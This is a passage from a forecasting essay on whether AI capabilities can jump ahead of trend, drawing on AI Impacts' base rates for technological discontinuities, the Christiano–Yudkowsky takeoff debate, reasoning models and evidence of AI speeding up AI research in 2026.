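where *L* is the amount of research labour, *E* is the number of experiments, both start at one, and *s* is the share for labour. With *s* at one third, ten times the labour raises effort by only 43%, and even unlimited labour would raise it by no more than 50%.

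| What grows tenfold | Research effort | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and experiments | 10 times | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Researchers only, partial substitutes for experiments | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Researchers only, poor substitutes for experiments | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

So the standard figures of 3.2 and 5.6 apply only if the whole research budget grows, including the processors for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power in AI companies was inconclusive. It suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expect little from either alone but a lot from both, the pessimistic row is more accurate. Randomly giving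 teams different amounts of each would be more reliable than asking managers, and using AI labour would make such a trial cheaper.

AI systems that do research complicate the estimate because they run on the same kind of processors as the experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. When processors are scarce, a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer processors for testing their ideas. A forecaster who counts all the processors as hardware for experiments and then adds the AI researchers as free effort counts some processors twice.

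AI systems may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they make it ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45%, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. However much they improve that process, the total gain can never exceed a factor of two. Progress would therefore be fast at first and then slow down, even if the number of AI researchers kept growing.

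## Checking how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

The estimates for hardware and for researchers both start from the details of one problem, and small errors can compound. It helps to compare the estimated lead with a base rate, which is how often technologies in general have jumped that far ahead of their trends. If such leads have been rare, the forecaster should look for a mistake before believing the estimate.

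AI Impacts spent several years collecting cases that can serve as a base rate for jumps ahead of trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans, cotton gins and chess programs.

### Measuring a jump in years

For each new record, the researchers worked out how long the old trend would have taken to make the same progress, then subtracted the time that had actually passed:

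jump in years = (new record − previous record) / (old progress per year) − (years since the previous record)

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which progress had been two units a year and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its trend all at once doesn't count as having jumped.

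For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. The Royal Navy's largest ships grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. The *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship launched in 1858, measured 22,990 tons. At 0.43% a year, that sixfold increase would have taken 419 years. It took three, so the ship was 416 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". A researcher then judged whether each old trend had been clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it, and jumps that passed this test were called "robust". The test has no formula, so another researcher might classify some jumps differently.

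The 38 trends contained 88 jumps, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can cause jumps in several trends.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
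| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by any object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
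| Ceramic superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) estimated that large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year. Only about one new record in 70 was such a jump, but these jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

At that rate, a forecaster who follows one trend for ten years should start by assuming a 1% chance of seeing a jump of a century or more. Someone who follows 50 unrelated trends for five years has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. A large jump somewhere is therefore much less surprising than one in the particular trend a forecaster is following.

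### What caused the ten largest breaks

In some of these cases, somebody wanted much more of something than anyone had wanted before. Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern* because he thought a giant ship was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It fired small shells and could reliably hit only a target the size of a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

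The Pyramid of Djoser probably belongs with these two. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) argues that many record-setting ships and buildings were built mainly because someone had the means and the desire, and the materials and methods already existed. These cases are closest to Brundage's argument about AlphaGo, since a forecaster could have asked in advance what a rich and determined sponsor might build.

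The Manhattan Project, which developed the first nuclear weapons, also involved a huge rise in spending, costing around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But nobody could have bought the same result ten years earlier, because physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that America tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it could. Because the discovery and the spending came at about the same time, the jump can't be credited to either alone.

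Several other jumps in one measure happened when a technology crossed a threshold on another. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster as their range increased, and the first to cross without stopping averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

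The ICBM was even less able to start gradually. It has no power for most of its flight, so it must be moving very fast to cross an ocean. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in the same trend had managed 288. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean in the 1950s was therefore bound to break the record by a wide margin. Forecasters could have predicted this jump from the speed and range of rockets, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings. The telegraph cables are similar, since telegraphs were already fast on land and engineers only had to get a working cable across the ocean.

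The jump in superconductors came from a discovery. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and a 1957 theory seemed to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and the following year a related material worked at over 90 kelvin. The George Washington Bridge is harder to classify, because its location made an unusually long span worthwhile, but its designer also relied on a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck.

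AI Impacts' researchers scored each of the ten jumps from 0 to 5 for how fundamentally new its approach was. The first telegraph cable, the transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and the ICBM scored 4 or 5, and the other six scored 2 or less. So a jump of more than a century doesn't always require a new kind of technology.

### From jumps to surges in effort

Three of the ten jumps (the *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and nuclear weapons) followed unusual spending or ambition, and the pyramid probably did too. This count involves a good deal of judgement, and only the Manhattan Project comes with a budget figure.

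Even an exact count would answer a different question from the forecaster's. It gives the share of jumps that followed a surge in effort, while someone who expects a surge wants to know how often one produces a jump. The two are related by

chance of a jump in a year with a surge = (yearly rate of jumps) × (share of jumps that follow a surge) / (share of years with a surge)

Suppose investment in a typical technology surges once a century, or with a 1% chance each year. With a 0.1% yearly chance of a jump and four in ten jumps following a surge, the chance that a surge is followed by a jump is 0.1% × 0.4 / 1%, or 4%. If surges come every 20 years, that chance falls to 0.8%. AI Impacts started from possible jumps and looked for their causes, so its cases don't show how often surges occur. They mostly leave out surges that weren't followed by a jump, as seems to have happened with public spending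 on renewable energy around 1980.

Measured returns to hardware are better evidence than a 4% base rate, so a forecaster who has them shouldn't let the base rate override them. But if the measurements imply a jump to a century ahead of trend, the base rate is a good reason to check them again.

### What tends to follow a jump

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in slope, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that someone who sees a jump should expect a much higher chance of further fast progress, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

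The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. They then rose by 129 miles an hour each year. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960.

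Of the 15 trends with slope changes, 14 had a slope change that came with a jump. But a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the share of jumps that come with a slope change, which is lower. Twenty trends had at least one jump, and 14 of those (70%) had a slope change at the same time as a jump. Many of the 20 jumped several times, however. If only one jump in each of the 14 trends came with a slope change, the share is 14 of 88 jumps, or 16%. The true share may be higher for the clearest jumps.

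Gaps in the data can also make a speed-up in progress look like a jump. If progress speeds up just after one record and the next record comes 20 years later, the new record will be far above the old trend, even though progress was steady at the faster rate for those 20 years.

The cause of a jump is probably a better guide to what comes next. Korzekwa finds that progress often accelerates after a major new method appears, because the first version is usually poor and leaves many easy improvements. The first transatlantic telegraph, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within about a month. Jumps that came from one sponsor's ambition can instead pull progress forward, leaving a long gap before the next advance. In two extreme cases, Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, and the ship *Great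 Eastern* kept its record for length for 41 years.

After a jump in AI, a forecaster should first find out whether it came from a method that others can improve or from a purchase that nobody plans to repeat. It can come from both, as with AlphaFold, whose sponsor stayed in the field and found a better method.

### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The top rating rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out.

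That jump happened because the association began testing some programs on a much faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, and the jump was larger by roughly that amount than on lists that hadn't changed their hardware. The faster hardware therefore seems to account for about 120 points of the jump, and the new program for most of the rest.

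The smoothness of this trend is weak evidence about what a rich sponsor can do. The association uses standard hardware, so a giant special-purpose machine like Deep Blue could never have caused a jump in its ratings.

AlexNet is the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other entry in the contest's first three years mislabelled at least 25%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this result was three years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend is a straight line in the error rate, four years if it is a straight line in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is a straight line in the reciprocal. The contest had run only twice before, so there is too little data to tell which of the three is right.

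### Where the base rate is weak

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. Its researchers gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends they studied, which they treat as an upper bound for technology in general.

The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author read briefly about each and judged that 12, or 24%, had seen a big jump. The author then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves 8% of the 50. Rounding this to 10%, and assuming a 1% chance of a jump per year for technologies that jump at all, again gives about 0.1% a year.

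The agreement depends on that guess of one third, which makes it less impressive. The 1% is also sensitive to the starting date. The average wait for a first big jump was 1,055 years counting from the first mention of a technology, but 88 years leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever came later. Quick judgements also seem to find too many jumps. A commenter who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation noted that it had covered eight of the 50 technologies. The post listed all eight as at least possible jumps, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three.

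How often a trend jumps also varies with the kind of measure. AI Impacts separates measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, from measures of overall product performance, which come close to the purpose of the work. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends in overall performance had two jumps in total, neither large. A playing-strength rating is closer to the second group, so the average for all 38 trends may overstate how often it jumps.

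Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend can depend on the measure chosen, as nuclear weapons show. They were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per weight, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear gain in energy per dollar. TNT cost roughly $10,000 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The early bombs cost about $17,000 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development included. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, which would make progress on those measures smoother. Grace still lists how effort affects the frequency of jumps as an open question.

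Many of the old trends were also unclear. Two cotton gins from the 1700s appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead of the trend, but perhaps only because nobody recorded the earlier gins. Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust.

Even with good data, the choice of trend curve can make a jump disappear. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* found 11 jumps of more than ten years in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships when it assumed linear or exponential growth. But 1 divided by the cube of tonnage falls in a nearly straight line, and extending that line gives no jumps. The line reaches zero in about 1869, which would mean infinitely large ships. On this trend, a ship launched in 1858 can be at most about 11 years early, whatever its size, so the *Great Eastern*, launched that year, has a lead of 11 years instead of 416.

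That curve was bound to fail by 1869, but it fits the earlier data well, and a forecaster in 1850 would have had some reason to use it. Changing the measure also makes a large difference. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere compared ships by length. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and by that measure it was only about 40 years ahead of the trend. As with stones and Elo in Go, the remedy is to choose the measure in advance and check it against an alternative, and to do the same for the curve.

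### Jumps of less than ten years

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold excludes most of the jumps that matter for AI. It would have excluded AlphaGo, which was about three years ahead of the earlier trend, the first AlphaFold, which was less than two years ahead, and AlexNet, which was three to six years ahead.

Jumps in AI are short partly because the field moves quickly, and the same improvement equals fewer years of progress on a faster trend. Spaceflight in the 1960s was similar. In 1968, Apollo 8 took people more than 1,000 times as high as Yuri Gagarin had gone in 1961, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) measures this as a jump of only five years.

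A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* did the same calculation for spending on AI. The largest AI projects then cost around $100 million, and a secret government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion. That is 10,000 times as much, but computing power for AI training had been growing so fast that a 10,000-fold increase amounted to slightly less than four years of growth. Even that surge in investment would have fallen well below AI Impacts' threshold.

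If an AI capability is on trend to arrive in eight years, a four-year jump halves the time left to prepare for it. So the rarity of century-long jumps is no reason to dismiss an estimate of three to eight years.

A forecaster can better check such an estimate by applying AI Impacts' formula to similar AI trends with a lower threshold. The chess ratings contain one four-year jump in 34 years, a rate of about 3% a year, which is 30 times the rate for large, robust jumps. This figure rests on a single event, in a list that standardizes hardware. Lower thresholds also pick up more noise. If a benchmark's records normally stray two years from the trend line, a three-year lead is weak evidence of a jump, so the forecaster should measure that scatter before choosing a threshold.

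## Judging whether a well-funded field can still jump

Go was a neglected problem when DeepMind took it up, whereas several companies now spend billions of dollars a year competing on language models. If jumps come mainly from neglect, forecasters should expect few of them in language models. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, and we can now compare their views with five years of results.

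### Why investment might smooth progress

Christiano argues that when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, giant jumps are usually rare and account for a small share of total progress. He also argues that many people will usually work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. He thought progress in Go could jump because almost nobody had invested in the game. The most powerful AI systems will be worth far more than a Go program, so he expected their arrival to be less surprising.

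Christiano also explained how investment makes the effect of new ideas more gradual. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it takes the lead, so the advance looks sudden. In a large field, investors notice the method earlier and spend heavily on it before it catches up, so a forecaster can track the performance of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Christiano thought solar power, digital computers and deep learning had all developed this way.

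He thought jumps were possible even in a crowded field. He gave about a 30% chance to a "fast takeoff", in which the world economy doubles in one year without first doubling over four years. A long run of surprising results would therefore refute his view, but a single one can't.

### Why a new idea might still break the trend

Yudkowsky thought the most important inventions make something work that didn't work at all before, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. In AI, he expected the crucial innovation to make some previously impossible step possible with a lot of computing power. It might look like a 20% improvement when its inventors published it, and its real effect would appear only when somebody combined it with other methods.

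He also doubted that investors would find the right method early, because they pay for what already works. For most of prehistory, someone who wanted speed would have bred faster cheetahs and ignored the apes whose descendants built cars. AI companies might likewise spend billions on profitable products while the decisive method received little investment. Christiano replied that an early, mediocre version of that method would be very valuable because it would speed up research. He expected it to attract huge investment years before it became dangerous.

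Yudkowsky's other objection was that people choose smooth measures after the fact. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. The year its IQ rises from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper, while the year it rises from 66 to 200 transforms society. Historians could later draw a smooth curve through both years, but that wouldn't have helped people at the time anticipate the transformation.

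This is a good reason to distrust a smooth curve that nobody drew in advance, like the formula that removes the *Great Eastern*'s enormous lead, but a weaker reason to distrust measures that people were tracking before the result.

### EfficientZero

In November 2021, Yudkowsky proposed a counterexample to Christiano's view: EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero, which used a similar approach, had needed far more experience, though it also played at a higher level. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into this line of research.

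EfficientZero's average score was almost three times the previous best, but Yudkowsky pointed out that this ratio wasn't a very informative measure of the gain. He wanted to know how much more experience the older method would need to match EfficientZero's score. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a version of MuZero that reuses old experience would need about four times as much.

Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and then fourfold again with EfficientZero. If so, EfficientZero was on trend. A small academic group had already beaten MuZero at learning from so little play. EfficientZero largely combined MuZero's planning with that group's better way of predicting what would happen in a game. DeepMind had also developed a similar method that it hadn't yet published.

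Yudkowsky accepted that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and didn't count against Christiano's view. He later conceded a "Bayes point", meaning the result had favoured Christiano's model over his own.

The exchange also showed how hard Christiano's view is to test. If the gain had been tenfold, he could have replied that few people were working on the problem, which he did call thousands of times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed a test, he was told that today's world was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind. Christiano answered by offering to bet on almost any question about AI. He also said that a major application from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would count against his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if the Atari work had turned out to be crucial for making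 robots useful.

### Where a field ends

One critic of Christiano's view asked how to decide what counts as a field. Before the Wright brothers, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if you include balloons and airships. After any surprising success, someone can defend the view by saying that few people were working on the winner's particular approach.

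Another participant partly answered the critic by arguing that progress should be jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones, because the ups and downs of many small fields average out. Christiano's theory can then apply at every scale, as long as the scale stays the same throughout an argument. The critic accepted this but pointed out that some small fields matter far more than others. The Manhattan Project might be a modest jump in an average over every kind of military technology, yet its effect on the world was enormous.

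The critic also suggested that the causation might run the other way, with people drawn to fields that offer many small, profitable improvements rather than fields that depend on a few difficult insights. If so, a large workforce is evidence that a field's progress has been smooth lately, but adding people wouldn't necessarily make progress smooth, and a jump could still come later. I think this is the most serious objection to Christiano's argument, because investment and smoothness would still be correlated, but the correlation would be much less useful for prediction.

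Forecasters can at least fix the field's boundary in advance. The field could include everyone trying to improve what customers pay for, such as the general ability of language models. Forecasters would then record how much of the field's money goes to each method. A jump in a tiny subfield counts against Christiano's view only if it also lifts the whole field well above its trend.

### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

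Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear question on which they disagreed, which was how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad gives the best school students six problems and nine hours to solve them. In late 2021, Christiano put the chance at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

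Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one on this evidence. That is a modest update, and both men had thought gold was unlikely.

The result is also better evidence about the speed of progress than about jumps. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024, so the final step was small. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025 at 4%, and neither of the 2025 systems solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

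### Reasoning models

Frontier language models are a better test, because the field was already attracting huge investment when its trend changed. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems.

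For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers looked for a change in four measures of ability:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- The time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time.
- A combined score from several mathematics benchmarks.
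- A score from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

They fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. One option used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. This allows both a step and a change of slope, like an interrupted time series, but the break depends on the type of model instead of the date.

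A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. They also checked whether removing some of the data would change the ranking of the curves.

The two separate lines predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the exact speed-up remains uncertain.

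WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like these. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly where companies could train on checkable answers. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the researchers could easily have missed a break in the trend.

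The index's published scores help separate the jump from the change in slope. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. In September 2026 it put the recent rate at about 14 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 7.4. The best early reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.4 in September 2024, up from the previous record of 132.3 in May. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about six and a half months, but it took a little under four. The first reasoning models were therefore only about three months ahead of the old trend.

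By November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, the lead had grown to nearly a year and a half. Most of that lead came from the steeper slope, so a forecaster who looked only for a dramatic jump in September 2024 would have missed the more important change.

The acceleration in April 2024 also came five months before the first reasoning model. The estimated date may be a little early, but other changes could have contributed. Companies were also giving models more computing power to answer each question, and these analyses can't separate the effect of that change from that of reinforcement learning.

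### Was reinforcement learning neglected?

The companies that built reasoning models were among the best-funded in the world, but they had spent little on training models to reason. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending a small amount on this training, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. These companies could afford to spend hundreds of millions, so the method was neglected even though the field was well funded.

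Spending then grew very quickly. OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much computing power to train o3 as o1, and it released o3 seven months after the first preview of o1. In July 2025, xAI said Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about ten times as much computing power as its predecessor's. That was about as much as xAI used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies rarely publish the actual amounts, so we can't calculate a reliable growth rate for the industry.

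A method's share of the budget limits how long such growth can last. If a company raises the share from *s* to *s′* without increasing its total budget, the method gets

log₂(s′/s) doublings

Raising a method's share of a company's total budget from 1% to 50% gives 5.6 doublings in spending on the method. If that spending grew tenfold every seven months, the company would use up those doublings in about a year. After that, spending on the method can grow only a little faster than the total budget.

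There is little sign that progress slowed after companies reached that limit, as it should have if this catch-up were the whole explanation. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year covers September 2024 to September 2026, a period ending more than a year after xAI's announcement, and the models that followed were above that trend. Neglect can explain why reinforcement learning took off so quickly, but something else must have helped keep progress going. Companies may have found better ways to use the method, or other inputs may have started to grow faster.

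These results partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano said in 2021 that AI would have to become far more competitive than language models were then before a single surprise would seriously challenge his view. Reasoning models came from the leading companies and improved gradually after a weak start, as he expected of a new method in a big field. But total spending on language models would have been a poor guide to what was coming, because it didn't show that one method was still cheap and could absorb many times more money. Yudkowsky was right that a crowded field can overlook something like this.

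### The above-trend models of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, it scored roughly eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic's models had been gaining nearly 16 points a year, so a gain of that size would normally have taken about six months. Mythos was therefore around four months ahead of the trend.

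Its effect on the slope was much less certain. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on one two-month gap.

More training compute is an obvious explanation. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Leaked information also described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, as you would expect if much of the gain came from size.

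But the old trend already includes the usual growth in compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, which is close to what the industry's long-run trend predicts for that date. If he is right, compute helps explain why Mythos beat smaller models but not why it beat the trend, unless Anthropic had previously been using less compute than its rivals. Anthropic attributed the improvement to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI assistance wasn't responsible. It kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check this.

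According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress from AI, although AI wrote most of its production code. If this is right, Argon is an example of Brundage's argument holding in a crowded field, because a company that was already spending heavily got ahead of the trend by spending more. But the company's explanation is hard to reconcile with The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), which reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

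Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. That was 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score from almost a year earlier, which put Fable five or six months ahead of a pace of 14 points a year, assuming Epoch AI hadn't rescaled the index in between. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within about a week.

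The tie didn't extend to every kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and Fable scored 17 points higher. So a company can catch up on the index and still be well behind on work that is harder to check.

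### Faster research as a rival explanation

The models of 2026 may be above trend because AI systems have started to speed up AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing, training compute and the use of AI.

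Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at that speed, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its old trend.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4, which would put the field about five months ahead, close to Fable's lead on the public index. METR offered two possible reasons for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

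The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes partly from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's internal models instead continue along a steeper line.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's claim that the gains behind Mythos came from human research.

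Researchers' productivity has to rise much more than the pace of progress does, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of it and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the field advances, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

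Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain, of about 12-fold. Still, the result depends heavily on the model of research used. In April, when staff reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, and by that estimate a 12-fold gain wouldn't be nearly enough.

Experiments are also a plausible alternative to AI labour. Denain and Wu note that the final training run is only the last step in developing a model. A company could therefore do far more research without an unusual rise in the compute used to train its finished models.

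In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the estimate of AI's share falls below half once research compute is included. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives 44% for AI labour. But the company would have had less reason to buy the extra compute without the AI labour, so one could also credit AI with part of the remainder. Whether both inputs can keep growing matters more for forecasting than how the credit is divided.

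Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecaster should give the conclusion some weight, since the investigators saw that evidence and Anthropic didn't pay them, but shouldn't treat the 80% figure as a measurement.

If METR is broadly right, the acceleration looks more like Christiano's account than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at research to speed up progress before AI that was great at it arrived. Yudkowsky expected the pieces of general intelligence to come together and progress to build on itself, perhaps slowly at first, rather than everything simply happening 50% faster. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, so the break Yudkowsky expects could still come later.

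### Signs a forecaster can check

A well-funded field can still jump if a promising method gets only a tiny part of its budget. The forecaster should estimate the method's current share and how far companies could raise it. Spending on a method that gets 0.1% of the budget can grow 500-fold before it reaches half the budget, while spending on one that gets 25% can only double.

Whether a field can still jump also depends on its share of the world's processors. According to Epoch AI, the leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the total supply. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how quickly chip makers can produce processors. A company that already used half of the world's AI compute could at most double its use by taking compute from others, so a sudden large increase in its hardware would be much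 less likely.

A count of competitors includes many companies that are too far behind to matter, so it is better to measure how long a leader stays ahead. These examples use scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model that took the lead | First rival to match or pass it | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11 months |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
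| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 months |
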